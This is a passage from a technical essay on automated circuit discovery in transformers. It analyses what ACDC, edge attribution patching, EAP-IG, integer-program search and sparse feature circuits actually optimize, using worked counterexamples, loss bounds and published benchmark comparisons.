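Conmy and colleagues give an example in which the price of an edge changes during the run. They built a one-layer transformer with two heads that each output 1, and an MLP that computes

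1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

from the heads' outputs x and y. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so this is an OR gate, which gives 1 if either head is active. Under zero ablation, removing one head changes nothing, while removing both changes the output to 0. ACDC removes the edge from the first head it tests, at no cost. The edge from the other head, which would also have cost nothing a moment earlier, is now essential and stays.

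Conmy and colleagues count this as a failure because the model uses both heads. But one head is enough for faithfulness, so the result succeeds as a search for the smallest faithful circuit and falls short only on completeness, which is a different goal. If two components in different layers back each other up like this at the same node, ACDC drops the one in the later layer when it uses the usual testing order.

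### How far the loss can rise

The paper proves no bound on the loss of the finished circuit, but one follows from step 4. Suppose a run removes r edges, and let H_0 = G, H_1, …, H_r be the circuits after each removal. Since L(G) = 0, the final loss is the sum of all the changes along the way:

L(H_r) = [L(H_1) − L(H_0)] + [L(H_2) − L(H_1)] + … + [L(H_r) − L(H_(r−1))] < rτ.

Each bracket is below τ because ACDC would otherwise have kept the edge. The final loss is therefore less than τ times the number of edges removed.

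For a language model, this bound is nearly useless. A run that keeps 68 of about 32,000 edges removes about 31,900, so at τ = 0.01 the bound is about 319 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and a uniform guess over them is never more than ln 50,257 ≈ 10.8 nats from the network's prediction. The bound therefore permits a circuit that does far worse than guessing at random. Lowering it to 10.8 nats would require a τ of about 0.00034, but the GPT-2 Small circuits that Conmy and colleagues show come from thresholds between about 0.004 and 0.06.

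The actual divergence is much lower than the bound. In Docstring, one of the paper's test cases, a small transformer with 1,377 edges completes the documentation of Python functions. At τ = 0.005, ACDC removed 1,119 edges, which gives a bound of 5.6 nats, but the measured divergence was 0.33. At τ = 0.095, it removed 1,343 edges, which gives a bound of about 128 nats, but the measured divergence was 1.2. At the lower threshold, each removal increased the divergence by only about 0.0003 nats on average.

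But step 4 alone can't guarantee a much better bound. Suppose a network adds up 1,000 units that each contribute 0.009, and the loss is the absolute error under zero ablation. At τ = 0.01, each removal raises the error by 0.009 and passes the test. ACDC therefore removes all 1,000 units and returns an empty circuit with an error of 9, close to the bound of 10.

ACDC doesn't guarantee a low loss, but after the run the researcher can measure the circuit's loss on the prompts and try a smaller τ if it is too high. No comparably easy check exists for size, because it would require knowing how small a faithful circuit could be.

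### How large the circuit can be

ACDC can also return a circuit many times larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues describe a family of networks that shows this. Each has one unit that outputs x, plus m pairs of units that cancel each other:

f(x) = x + [ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)] + … + [ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)], for x between 0 and 1.

Every bracket is zero, so f(x) = x, and the unit x alone is a faithful circuit. The full network has 2m + 1 units.

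Hadad and colleagues use these networks as a counterexample for a test that requires exactly equal outputs, but ACDC's test fails on them too. Suppose the loss is the squared error under zero ablation, averaged over inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Removing any one unit, whether the unit x or half of a pair, shifts the output up or down by x, so the loss rises from 0 to the average of x², which is 1/3. ACDC therefore keeps every unit at any threshold up to 1/3. With m = 50, it returns 101 units when one would be enough. Because m can be arbitrarily large, ACDC has no constant-factor approximation guarantee.

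Changing the order of the tests or making a second pass doesn't help here, because removing any single unit from the full network fails the test. Testing pairs of units as well would work for this network and would take 5,050 extra tests when m = 50. But GPT-2 Small has about 528 million pairs of edges, and another network could contain groups of three units that cancel only together, such as x, x and −2x.

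Exact cancellation is contrived, but trained networks contain components with opposing effects. On the name-completion task, some heads in GPT-2 Small raise the score of the right name and others lower it. It is unclear how often such opposition leaves surplus edges in an ACDC circuit.

### What a fixed test would guarantee

Hadad and colleagues prove several results about greedy deletion, but their test differs from ACDC's. Their procedure also goes through the elements one by one, removing an element if the remaining circuit satisfies a fixed condition, such as L(C) ≤ ε. They cite Conmy and colleagues for a condition of this type, in which a KL divergence must stay below a threshold. However, ACDC's threshold applies to the increase at each step, not to the total.

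The two tests can give opposite results. With ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.01, a removal that raises the loss from 0 to 0.02 passes the fixed test but fails ACDC's, while one that raises it from 0.400 to 0.405 does the reverse. With the fixed test, the loss never exceeds ε, so the finished circuit is guaranteed to be faithful on the inputs used for testing.

Hadad and colleagues show that a single pass with a fixed test passes through a quasi-minimal circuit at some point, provided the empty circuit is unfaithful. The procedure can't remove every element, so at some point it must keep one. The circuit at that point is faithful but would be unfaithful without that element, which is what quasi-minimal means.

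The *finished* circuit may lack this property. Suppose three units contribute 1, 1 and −1, and the network outputs 1 if their total is positive. The full total is 1. A single pass in this order behaves as follows:

- Removing the first unit would leave 0, so it stays.
- Removing the second unit would also leave 0, so it stays.
- Removing the third unit leaves 2, so it goes.

The final circuit contains the two positive units, either of which could now be removed without changing the output. The first two tests were correct for the circuit at the time, but their results no longer held once the negative unit was removed. A second pass would remove one of the positive units and reach the smallest faithful circuit.

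Repeating the pass until nothing changes always produces a locally minimal circuit. The last pass tests every remaining element and removes none, so each is necessary given the others. In the worst case, each pass removes only one element, so the number of tests grows with the square of the size of the graph. For GPT-2 Small, this means up to 528 million tests, compared with 32,491 for a single pass. As in the networks with cancelling pairs, a locally minimal circuit can still be much larger than the smallest one.

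If faithfulness under the test is monotonic, meaning that adding elements never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, a single pass produces a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose instead that the finished circuit C contained a smaller faithful circuit C′, and pick an element of C that is not in C′. When the procedure tested this element, the current circuit still included all of C, so removing the element would have left a circuit that included C′. By monotonicity, that circuit would have been faithful, and the procedure would have removed the element. But the element is in C, so C′ cannot exist.

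Ordinary faithfulness tests are not monotonic in general, as the six-node XOR network shows, and they may not be monotonic on trained networks either. Conmy and colleagues tracked the logit difference, the gap between the network's scores for the right and the wrong name, during a run of an early version of ACDC. The difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, with the full model's value in between, so removing edges sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it. Hadad and colleagues also construct tests that are monotonic by design and apply them to small vision networks.

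Monotonicity doesn't guarantee a small circuit either. Suppose a network has a hub unit, 100 other units and 100 OR gates. Each gate receives the hub and one of the other units, and the network outputs 1 only if all the gates do. A set of units is faithful if it includes the hub or all 100 of the others, and adding units to a faithful set keeps it faithful. If the procedure tests the hub first, it removes the hub and has to keep the other 100 units. In any other order, it ends with the hub alone. Both results are subset-minimal, but one is 100 times the size of the other.

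Trying several orders would almost certainly find the hub in this network. *LAWFUL* takes this approach. Its search first adds components one at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the loss most, until the loss is within a set limit. It then prunes in eight random orders, testing every deletion against that same limit. Using several orders makes the result less dependent on order, but the deletion step could still fail in all eight if the network has cancelling components.

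### Is ACDC suited to quasi-minimal problems?

Adolfi and colleagues describe ACDC as "well-equipped to solve" quasi-minimal circuit problems. Because ACDC runs in polynomial time, they think it is unlikely to solve the problems they prove hard, such as finding a minimal sufficient circuit within a size limit. They think this combination explains why ACDC finds interesting circuits and why those circuits often contain unnecessary parts.

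The claim is correct for the problem as they define it, with one qualification. Their quasi-minimal problem requires exact agreement with the network's output. If we set the loss to 0 when the outputs agree and 1 when they differ, ACDC with a threshold of at most 1 rejects every removal that changes the output. The loss therefore stays at 0 throughout, so the marginal test and the fixed test coincide. At the first rejection, the current circuit and the neuron ACDC failed to remove together solve the problem. The qualification is that ACDC keeps running after that, and by the end the breaking point may have disappeared, as it did with the three units.

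The argument does not apply to a continuous loss such as the KL divergence. Quasi-minimality requires a faithful circuit, but the loss can build up over many small steps, so the finished circuit may exceed the researcher's tolerance. One could take the circuit at a point where ACDC tests an edge and keeps it, and set the tolerance to the circuit's loss at that point. That circuit would be quasi-minimal by definition, but only for a tolerance chosen after the fact.

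Quasi-minimality is also too weak to explain why ACDC finds small circuits. The full network is usually quasi-minimal itself, so a method can satisfy this condition without removing any edges. When ACDC returns 68 edges out of 32,000, the circuit must be small because most edges in that network have little effect on the task when ACDC tests them.

### The evidence from 2023

Conmy and colleagues evaluated ACDC mainly by comparing its circuits with circuits researchers had found by hand. In the best-known result, on a year-completion task they call Greater-Than, ACDC selected 68 edges, all of them in the hand-found circuit, and recovered all five of that circuit's component types.

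This run's metric was the difference between the probability of the years that make sense and the probability of those that don't, rather than the KL divergence, with τ = 0.01585. The summed bound would be about 506, but the metric can never change by more than 2. The hand-found circuit has 262 edges as Conmy and colleagues encode it, so ACDC recovered about a quarter of them. It might have missed important edges, or the reference might contain unnecessary ones. Conmy and colleagues warn that the reference circuits probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones. Even agreement with them would not show that a circuit was the smallest possible.

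Results at a single threshold can also be misleading, so the paper varied τ and calculated the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots the share of reference edges a method finds against the share of other edges it includes. A perfect method scores 1, and random selection scores about 0.5. The table gives ACDC's scores with corrupted activations.

| Task | KL divergence | Task-specific metric |
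|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| Name completion | 0.869 | 0.589 |

On Greater-Than, the metric used to find the 68-edge circuit did slightly worse than chance over the whole range of thresholds. The paper joins the points of the curve cautiously, which lowers both metrics' scores somewhat.

A later summary, *Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Atkinson and Prakash, 2024), reports an overall score of 0.596 for ACDC and 0.692 for subnetwork probing, a method that uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. It also lists Docstring among ACDC's weak tasks. But the ACDC paper's own table gives averages of about 0.72 for ACDC and 0.66 for subnetwork probing, using KL divergence for the three language tasks and output distance for two others. The figures may come from different versions of the paper. Atkinson adds, as his own view, that ACDC's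 value lies less in the algorithm than in the idea that one can automate circuit discovery and test the result against known circuits.

The two other tasks are the only ones whose correct circuit is known for certain, because they use tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into the weights of a transformer. One program computes the proportion of x's in a list so far, and the other reverses a list. With corrupted activations, ACDC scored 0.679 on the first and 0.200 on the second. With zero ablation, which ACDC's designers consider less realistic, it recovered both circuits perfectly, and Conmy and colleagues report that this worked at any threshold above zero. Zero ablation was no better in general. On name completion, it lowered ACDC's score with KL divergence from 0.869 to 0.539. On Docstring, with logit difference as the metric and τ = 0.067, it produced a circuit of 177 edges with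 a divergence of 3.35, compared with 98 edges and 0.67 for corrupted activations.

ACDC also tended to miss negative name movers, the heads that lower the score of the correct name. With logit difference as the metric, it didn't find them at any threshold. This follows from step 4, because removing a harmful head improves the score, so the measured drop in score is negative and below every positive τ. The resulting circuits can perform the task better than the full model. Some reached a logit difference above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model.

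KL divergence should reduce this problem, since it penalizes any departure from the model's predictions, including an improvement. At τ = 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all among the 26 in the hand-found circuit, but none were negative heads. At τ = 0.00398 it did find negative heads, but the circuit had 443 edges and included many heads absent from the earlier work. Conmy and colleagues also tried removing an edge only if the metric changed by less than τ in either direction. This rule would keep harmful heads that have a large effect, but with either metric it did worse than the standard test on name completion.

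Conmy and colleagues scrambled some of a network's weights so that it could no longer perform the task, then searched it for circuits that matched the original network. Subnetwork probing had some success finding such circuits, particularly with zero ablation, which suggests that it can construct a circuit that the network doesn't really use. ACDC appeared less prone to this error than subnetwork probing.

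In at least one experiment, ACDC gave better results when it went through the heads of each layer in increasing rather than decreasing order. The experiment used an induction task, continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, on a two-layer network with 305 edges. Conmy and colleagues had no rule for choosing the order in advance.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides more recent evidence that ACDC's choice of edges is partly arbitrary. The paper applies ACDC to a copying task in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The prompts used tokens from four frequency bands or a mixed control group, and three runs for each model and condition gave 75 circuits. Even runs within the same band selected different edges, but the circuits were largely interchangeable in function. In the four larger models, a core of edges common to most bands recovered at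 least 99% of the circuits' performance. If this core is smaller than the individual circuits, as seems likely, many of the edges that ACDC kept were unnecessary for the measured accuracy. According to the paper, the models contain redundant routes, and a greedy search has to keep some and discard others, so small differences in the prompts can change which ones it keeps.

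## What does edge attribution patching optimize?

ACDC runs the network once for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of ablating each edge using two forward passes and one backward pass in total. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) developed it in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* from attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023. EAP scores all edges in the full network and keeps those with the highest scores, without ever running the resulting circuit.

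### The score of an edge

Let L be a measure of task performance, such as the logit difference, and let x_i be the total input to component i. The edge j → i carries y_j on the clean prompt and y′_j on the corrupted one, so ablating it changes x_i by y′_j − y_j. If this change is small, its effect on L is roughly the change multiplied by the slope of L:

s(j → i) = (y′_j − y_j) · ∂L/∂x_i.

This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion around the clean run. Both factors are vectors, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and summing the products. A score of −0.3 predicts that ablating the edge will lower the logit difference by 0.3.

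The gradient ∂L/∂x_i depends only on the receiving component, because x_i is a sum and the same small change to any of its terms has the same effect on L. GPT-2 Small has 445 such inputs (three for each of the 144 heads, one for each of the 12 MLPs and one for the final output), and a single backward pass computes the gradients for all of them. Forward passes on the clean and corrupted prompts supply the activations, and multiplying the activation differences by the gradients gives the edge scores. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that the number of passes grows with the number of edges for exact patching but stays constant for attribution patching.

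### An easy problem in place of a hard one

EAP sorts the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k. This exactly solves the following problem:

maximize the sum of |s(e)| over the edges e in C, subject to |C| ≤ k.

The k highest-scoring edges have the largest total score of any k-edge circuit, because a circuit that left one of them out would contain a lower-scoring edge, and swapping the two would raise the sum. Finding these edges only requires sorting the scores, which takes a fraction of a second for a few tens of thousands of edges.

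The intended problem was to minimize the loss of a circuit with at most k edges. EAP's objective is related to this problem if each score is accurate and the effects of separate ablations add up. The circuit's performance then differs from the network's by the sum of the removed edges' signed scores. The size of this difference is at most the sum of their absolute scores, which EAP minimizes by keeping the edges with the largest absolute scores. So even under these assumptions, EAP minimizes an upper bound on the change in performance, because positive and negative effects among the removed edges may cancel. Finding the set of removed edges whose effects cancel best would be a version of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard.

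The sum is easy to maximize because each edge has a fixed value, whatever else is in the circuit. But in the network that encodes the triangle problem, the neuron for a line is useful only if the neurons for both its endpoints are also in the circuit, and a sum of separate scores can't represent such a condition.

Keeping the top k edges by absolute score is still common. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) does this with a later version of the score. It defines the size of a faithful circuit as the first k on a grid at which the circuit recovers at least 85% of the model's performance. A smaller set of edges, chosen differently, might also reach 85%, so this k is only an upper bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit.

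### Wrong estimates and effects that don't add up

The score of a single edge can be wrong because the slope at the clean input may change on the way to the corrupted input. Suppose a network outputs y = min(1, 2A), where A is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Ablating A lowers the output from 1 to 0. But at the clean input 2A is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a small change in A doesn't affect the output. The slope is therefore zero, and EAP gives A a score of 0.

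A different error arises from adding the scores. Let

y = min(1, A + B),

with A = B = 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The slope is again zero, so both scores are 0. This time, both estimates are correct, because with either edge ablated the other keeps the output at 1. But ablating both lowers the output from 1 to 0, while the scores add up to a predicted change of 0. Measuring each edge exactly would not help. (This is the same function as the OR gate that Conmy and colleagues built to show how ACDC drops one of two redundant heads.)

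This can make EAP's circuit much larger than necessary. Suppose 100 further edges each add 0.001 to the output, for a clean output of 1.1. Each of these edges has a score of 0.001 in absolute value, so EAP ranks all of them above A and B. EAP then needs 101 edges to recover 85% of the output, although A alone gives 1 out of 1.1, or 91%. Dividing the same 0.1 among more edges can make the ratio of EAP's circuit size to the smallest circuit size arbitrarily large, so EAP has no constant-factor approximation guarantee. ACDC with a threshold of 0.01 would remove the 100 small edges and either A or B, but keep the other, because it measures each edge again in the circuit that remains.

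Syed and colleagues checked their estimates on Docstring, the Python documentation task, where the network is small enough to ablate every edge. The scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects. On average, an edge's true effect was about 0.53 times its score, so they conclude that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are. But together these two figures imply that scores and true effects have almost the same spread, so noise could explain the factor of two even if the scores don't generally exaggerate effects. Some individual scores were far too high, especially for edges from the input embeddings, where the effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its corrupted value.

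In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) used exact patching of attention heads to measure interactions directly. They proved that the effect of ablating several components together equals the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group. In the example with A and B, this gives 1 = 0 + 0 + 1. For two components in series, each useless without the other, it gives 1 = 1 + 1 − 1.

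On name completion in GPT-2 Small, ablating the 26 heads of the hand-found circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. These effects sum to 6.19, but ablating all 144 heads together lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the 118 heads therefore lowers the logit difference when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated. None of these figures relies on gradient estimates, so the whole discrepancy comes from interactions between heads. For example, ablating the name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, increased one backup head's effect from 0.05 to 0.31.

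Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show that a component's effect depends little on what the rest of the network is doing if the clean and corrupted prompts produce similar activations, and not at all if the later layers are affine, meaning linear apart from a constant. This dependence was negligible throughout 99 of 129 small transformers compiled with tracr, so methods that treat effects as separate may look better on such models than they would on trained ones.

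### Averaging the gradient along a path

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address the problem of flat slopes by measuring the gradient at several points. Their method, EAP-IG, borrows integrated gradients from earlier work on attributing a model's output to its inputs. It blends the embeddings of the two prompts in m steps and averages the gradients:

s_IG(j → i) = (y′_j − y_j) · (1/m) × [sum over k = 1, …, m of ∂L/∂x_i at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)],

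where z and z′ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. With m = 1, the only point is the clean prompt, and the formula reduces to EAP.

In the example with A and B, both edges rise together from 0 to 1 along the path. Until they reach 0.5, their sum is below the cap and the slope is 1. After that the slope is 0. The average slope is 0.5, so each edge gets a score of 0.5 in absolute value, and the two scores add up to the true joint effect of 1. With the five steps that Hanna and colleagues use, two of the five gradients are 1 and each edge gets 0.4. A second-order correction at the clean input, by contrast, would leave both scores at 0, because the function is completely flat there. (*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction for attribution patching.)

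If we add back the 100 small edges, EAP-IG selects A or B first and recovers 91% of the output with one edge. It then selects the other, which adds nothing. Scoring each edge 0.5 fairly divides the credit for their joint effect, but it doesn't mean that a circuit with only one of them recovers half of that effect.

EAP-IG has no constant-factor guarantee either. If A and B are replaced with 1,000 interchangeable edges, any one of which is enough to bring the output to 1, each gets a score of 0.001. If 50 other edges contribute 0.002 each, EAP-IG selects all 50 first and needs 51 edges to recover 85% of the output, although any one of the interchangeable edges would be enough.

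Averaging gradients also lets EAP-IG use the KL divergence, which plain EAP cannot. The divergence is zero without ablation and can never be negative, so the clean run is a minimum, where the gradient is zero and plain EAP gives every edge a score of 0. Near the minimum, the divergence grows with the square of the change. If the network gives each of two possible answers a probability of 0.5, shifting one to 0.51 produces a divergence of about 0.0002, and shifting it to 0.52 produces about 0.0008. A first-order estimate misses this growth, so Syed and colleagues used task-specific metrics. In EAP-IG, only the last of the five steps falls on the clean prompt, so the other four can have non-zero gradients.

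Edge attribution patching with KL divergence adds up estimates for single edges. The sum doesn't include the divergence of the finished circuit, which researchers later use to judge it. *Beyond Patching* (2026) argues that scoring edges this way directly optimizes that divergence, but this is true only in a loose sense.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks with GPT-2 Small, measuring faithfulness as the share of the gap between corrupted and clean performance that a circuit recovers. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task. The difference was largest on naming a word's category and making a verb agree with its subject. On verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. With budgets of 100 and 200 edges, nothing remained after the experimenters removed the parts that weren't connected to both input and output. The task requires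 the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, but EAP had scored that edge too low. Because EAP adds edge scores, a circuit can also contain nearly every edge of an important route and still transmit nothing.

It is less clear why EAP-IG works better. Its scores correlated more strongly with the true single-edge effects than EAP's did (above 0.8 on every task), but its errors were not consistently smaller. Over all edges, its ranking matched the exact ranking less closely than EAP's did, and it matched more closely only among roughly the top 50 edges, which may be the ones that matter. Using more than two steps made little difference, and averaging the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts worked about as well on five of the six tasks.

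### Did EAP outperform ACDC?

Syed and colleagues claim in their paper's title that edge attribution patching (EAP) outperforms ACDC. They compared the two methods on name completion, Greater-Than and Docstring, using circuits that researchers had found by hand as the reference. EAP had the largest area under the ROC curve on the first two tasks, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on Docstring. Like ACDC's original evaluation, this measures only how well a method recovers edges that researchers had already selected. Syed and colleagues did not test whether EAP's circuits were faithful or as small as possible.

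Edge attribution patching is an approximation, yet it surprisingly beat a method based on exact ablations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* explains the result by noting that recovering a circuit depends more on the order of the scores than on their size. That is plausible for this comparison, but ranking single edges well doesn't ensure that the top k edges work together.

Hanna and colleagues found that an EAP circuit can contain most of the components of a reference circuit and still have low faithfulness. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found name-completion circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%.

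ACDC did better than EAP in a later comparison, reversing the earlier order. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) applied both methods to a small network with eight sets of inputs, allowing each method the same number of edges, from three to ten. It then compared the circuits with reference edges from a separate topological analysis. ACDC kept all the reference edges for seven of the eight input sets, and EAP for four. EAP-IG kept them all for eight sets with a logit-based metric and for seven with KL divergence. These circuits are tiny, and the test again measures agreement with a reference, so it doesn't settle which method finds better circuits in language models.

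*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) compared EAP with Edge Pruning, the gradient-descent method of Bhaskar and colleagues. On name completion, with about 94% of the edges removed, EAP's circuit had a logit difference of 3.13 and Edge Pruning's had 3.48. EAP missed some of the S-inhibition heads, which stop the name movers from choosing the wrong name. These heads work with other heads and had low individual scores. But EAP took four seconds, compared with 2,921 for Edge Pruning.

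Gu and colleagues use EAP with a very low threshold to discard the least promising edges, then run Edge Pruning on the rest. This took 1,579 seconds and gave a logit difference of 3.42. Syed and colleagues had already recommended running EAP and then ACDC, after this combination improved on EAP alone for Docstring. As a first filter, EAP only has to keep the important edges, even if it ranks them incorrectly.

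### Solving the surrogate exactly

In their main experiments, Hanna and colleagues used a greedy search that starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge leading into a component already in the circuit. They did this because keeping the top k edges often leaves disconnected pieces. The greedy search produced more faithful circuits than keeping the top k edges, but it doesn't always find the connected circuit with the highest total score, because a low-scoring edge may be the only way to reach several high-scoring ones. Hanna and colleagues suspect that finding the best connected circuit is NP-hard, but don't prove it.

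Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, replaced the greedy search with an integer linear program. Such a program maximizes a weighted sum of variables that may only take whole values, subject to linear constraints. Solvers can find the exact optimum for many practical instances, though they may take very long. Here each edge e has an EAP-IG score a(e) and a variable x_e, which is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 otherwise. The program maximizes the sum of a(e)x_e under these constraints:

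- The circuit has at most k edges.
- It includes the network's input and output nodes.
- An edge can be in the circuit only if the nodes at both its ends are.
- Every node in the circuit except the input has at least one incoming edge in the circuit, and every node except the output has at least one outgoing edge.

Because the graph has no loops, the last constraint places every selected edge on a route from input to output.

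Nikankin and colleagues report that the program clearly beat the greedy search on total score in early experiments, but they give no figures. They then evaluated the circuits with two scores from the MIB benchmark, both based on the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. CMD is the area between the curve and the ideal value of 1, so lower is better. CPR is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The table gives the results on the validation data for the program alone. Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 are language models with 0.5 billion and 2 billion parameters, respectively.

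| Task and model | CMD, greedy | CMD, program | CPR, greedy | CPR, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion, GPT-2 Small | 0.0411 | 0.0370 | 2.9302 | 2.9153 |
| Name completion, Qwen-2.5 | 0.0254 | 0.0242 | 2.2553 | 2.1928 |
| Name completion, Gemma-2 | 0.0564 | 0.0646 | 5.4410 | 5.3489 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.1403 | 0.1348 | 1.2421 | 1.3844 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.1234 | 0.1253 | 1.8217 | 1.8240 |
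| Easy science questions, Gemma-2 | 0.0417 | 0.0477 | 1.9217 | 1.9197 |

The program did better in five of the twelve comparisons. It did worse on CMD in all three comparisons with Gemma-2, and on CPR in four of six.

Nikankin and colleagues also tried two changes to how the scores are used to select edges. One requires a minimum share of edges with positive scores, because ranking by absolute score can include too many edges that harm performance. The other, bootstrapping, recomputes the scores on ten random resamples of the data and discards edges whose average score is not reliably positive or negative. They introduced it because some edges' scores changed sign from one sample to another, so the data don't determine whether ablating those edges would help or harm performance. The sign changed for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 Small on name completion and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple choice, excluding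 edges with an average score of practically zero.

Nikankin and colleagues report test-data results for the program only in combination with these changes. They combine it with the minimum share for CMD and with bootstrapping for CPR.

| Task and model | CMD, greedy | CMD, program with minimum share | CPR, greedy | CPR, program with bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion, GPT-2 Small | 0.0308 | 0.0294 | 2.4901 | 2.5061 |
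| Name completion, Qwen-2.5 | 0.0374 | 0.0370 | 2.2658 | 2.5092 |
| Name completion, Gemma-2 | 0.0658 | 0.0760 | 5.6155 | 5.4516 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.1846 | 0.1820 | 1.0612 | 1.0926 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.0880 | 0.0907 | 1.8769 | 1.9145 |
| Easy science questions, Gemma-2 | 0.0458 | 0.0451 | 1.9104 | 1.8918 |

The combinations improved eight of the twelve results, several by about 1%, and worsened the other four, all with Gemma-2. The largest gain, in CPR for Qwen-2.5 on name completion, probably came from bootstrapping. On the validation data there, bootstrapping with the greedy search raised CPR from 2.2553 to 2.6196, and adding the program lowered it to 2.5894. The best validation CMD for GPT-2 Small, 0.0221, also came from the greedy search without the program, using a minimum share of positive edges.

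The program reliably increased the total score, but faithfulness often failed to improve. Poor search can't explain this, because the program finds the best total score that its constraints allow. The fault must lie largely in using total score as a surrogate for faithfulness. The evidence covers only six combinations of task and model, with small differences and no error bars, but it gives little reason to expect that optimizing the same sum better would improve faithfulness much.

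Nikankin and colleagues attribute the result to a gap between the attribution scores and each edge's true importance, and suggest that better scores could reveal the program's full benefit. But the program would still assume that effects add, and even exact single-edge effects don't reliably lead to the best circuit. Hanna and colleagues had already tried exact effects with their greedy search. These gave clearly more faithful circuits than EAP-IG on name completion when both used the logit difference, and somewhat better small circuits on a gender-bias task. They had no clear advantage on Greater-Than or on matching capitals to countries, and they did worse than EAP-IG with KL divergence on the word-category task.

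Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, instead selected circuits by their measured faithfulness. They looked for circuits that explain how a Llama model with 386,713 edges answers a single exam question. For each question, they wrote nine paraphrases with the help of another model, computed EAP-IG scores for all ten versions and built a circuit from each set of scores. They then ran all ten circuits on the original question and kept the most faithful. With 5,000 edges, these circuits reached an average faithfulness of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges to reach the same level, and using more integration steps did not help. The comparison favours this method because the best of ten circuits is chosen by the same measure used to evaluate it, and a faithfulness of 0.6 on one question is a modest standard. Still, the smaller circuits exist, so by this measure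 the EAP-IG circuits were typically about 40 times larger than necessary.

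## What do sparse feature circuits optimize?

Sparse feature circuits use much the same attribution scores as EAP but apply them to different units. An attention head or neuron usually takes part in many unrelated behaviours, so a circuit made of heads can be faithful but hard to interpret. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2025) instead builds circuits from features, which are directions in the network's activations that each tend to represent one recognizable concept, such as a plural subject.

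### Features and errors as nodes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns these directions without labels. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x = f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2 + … + f_n v_n + b + ε.

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is the feature's strength on the current input, b is a constant, and the error ε is what the other terms don't reconstruct. Training penalizes both large errors and large total feature activation, so only a few f_i are above zero on any one input. Researchers call the set of features a dictionary.

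Including ε makes the two sides exactly equal, so replacing x with the right-hand side leaves the network's output unchanged. Marks and colleagues can therefore treat every f_i and every ε as a node of the computational graph, with a separate node for each position in the text.

This graph is very large. For Pythia-70M, which has six layers and activation vectors of 512 numbers, Marks and colleagues trained one dictionary for the embeddings and three for each layer, covering the attention layer, the MLP and the residual stream. Each of these 19 dictionaries has 32,768 features, so a six-token prompt has about 3.7 million feature nodes. Most features are inactive on a given prompt, but if even 1% were active, there would be about 37,000 active nodes, more than the number of edges in the usual graph of GPT-2 Small. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, they used a published collection of dictionaries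 called Gemma Scope.

### A filter with two thresholds

The procedure needs pairs of prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a metric m, such as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". It then works as follows:

1. Estimate each node's indirect effect, the change in m when the node takes its value from the other prompt.
2. Average the estimates over the dataset, and keep every node whose average exceeds a threshold T_N in absolute value.
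3. Estimate the effects of the edges between nodes in a similar way, and keep those above a second threshold T_E.

The estimates come from integrated gradients with ten steps along a path between the node's own two values. In EAP-IG, the path instead blends the embeddings of the two prompts. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated the effects of the first MLP and the early residual stream.

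Writing s(a) for the average estimated effect of node a, step 2 exactly solves this problem:

maximize the sum of |s(a)| over the nodes a in C, minus T_N · |C|.

Each node adds |s(a)| − T_N to the total, whatever else is in the circuit, so including exactly the nodes with |s(a)| > T_N maximizes the total. The threshold acts as a penalty per node, much like τ in ACDC, but the filter uses effects in the full model and doesn't compare sets of nodes. The circuit's size is the number of nodes that pass the threshold.

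No step checks whether a node is still needed given the others. Features whose effects cancel can all pass the filter, like the paired units that ACDC fails to remove. Features that compensate for each other's removal can all score 0 and be dropped, as in EAP.

The edge threshold gets even less scrutiny. Marks and colleagues measure faithfulness by ablating the *nodes* outside the circuit, so any discarded edge between two remaining nodes still carries its signal during the test. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the edges in the final diagram are enough to produce the behaviour.

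### Circuit sizes and scores

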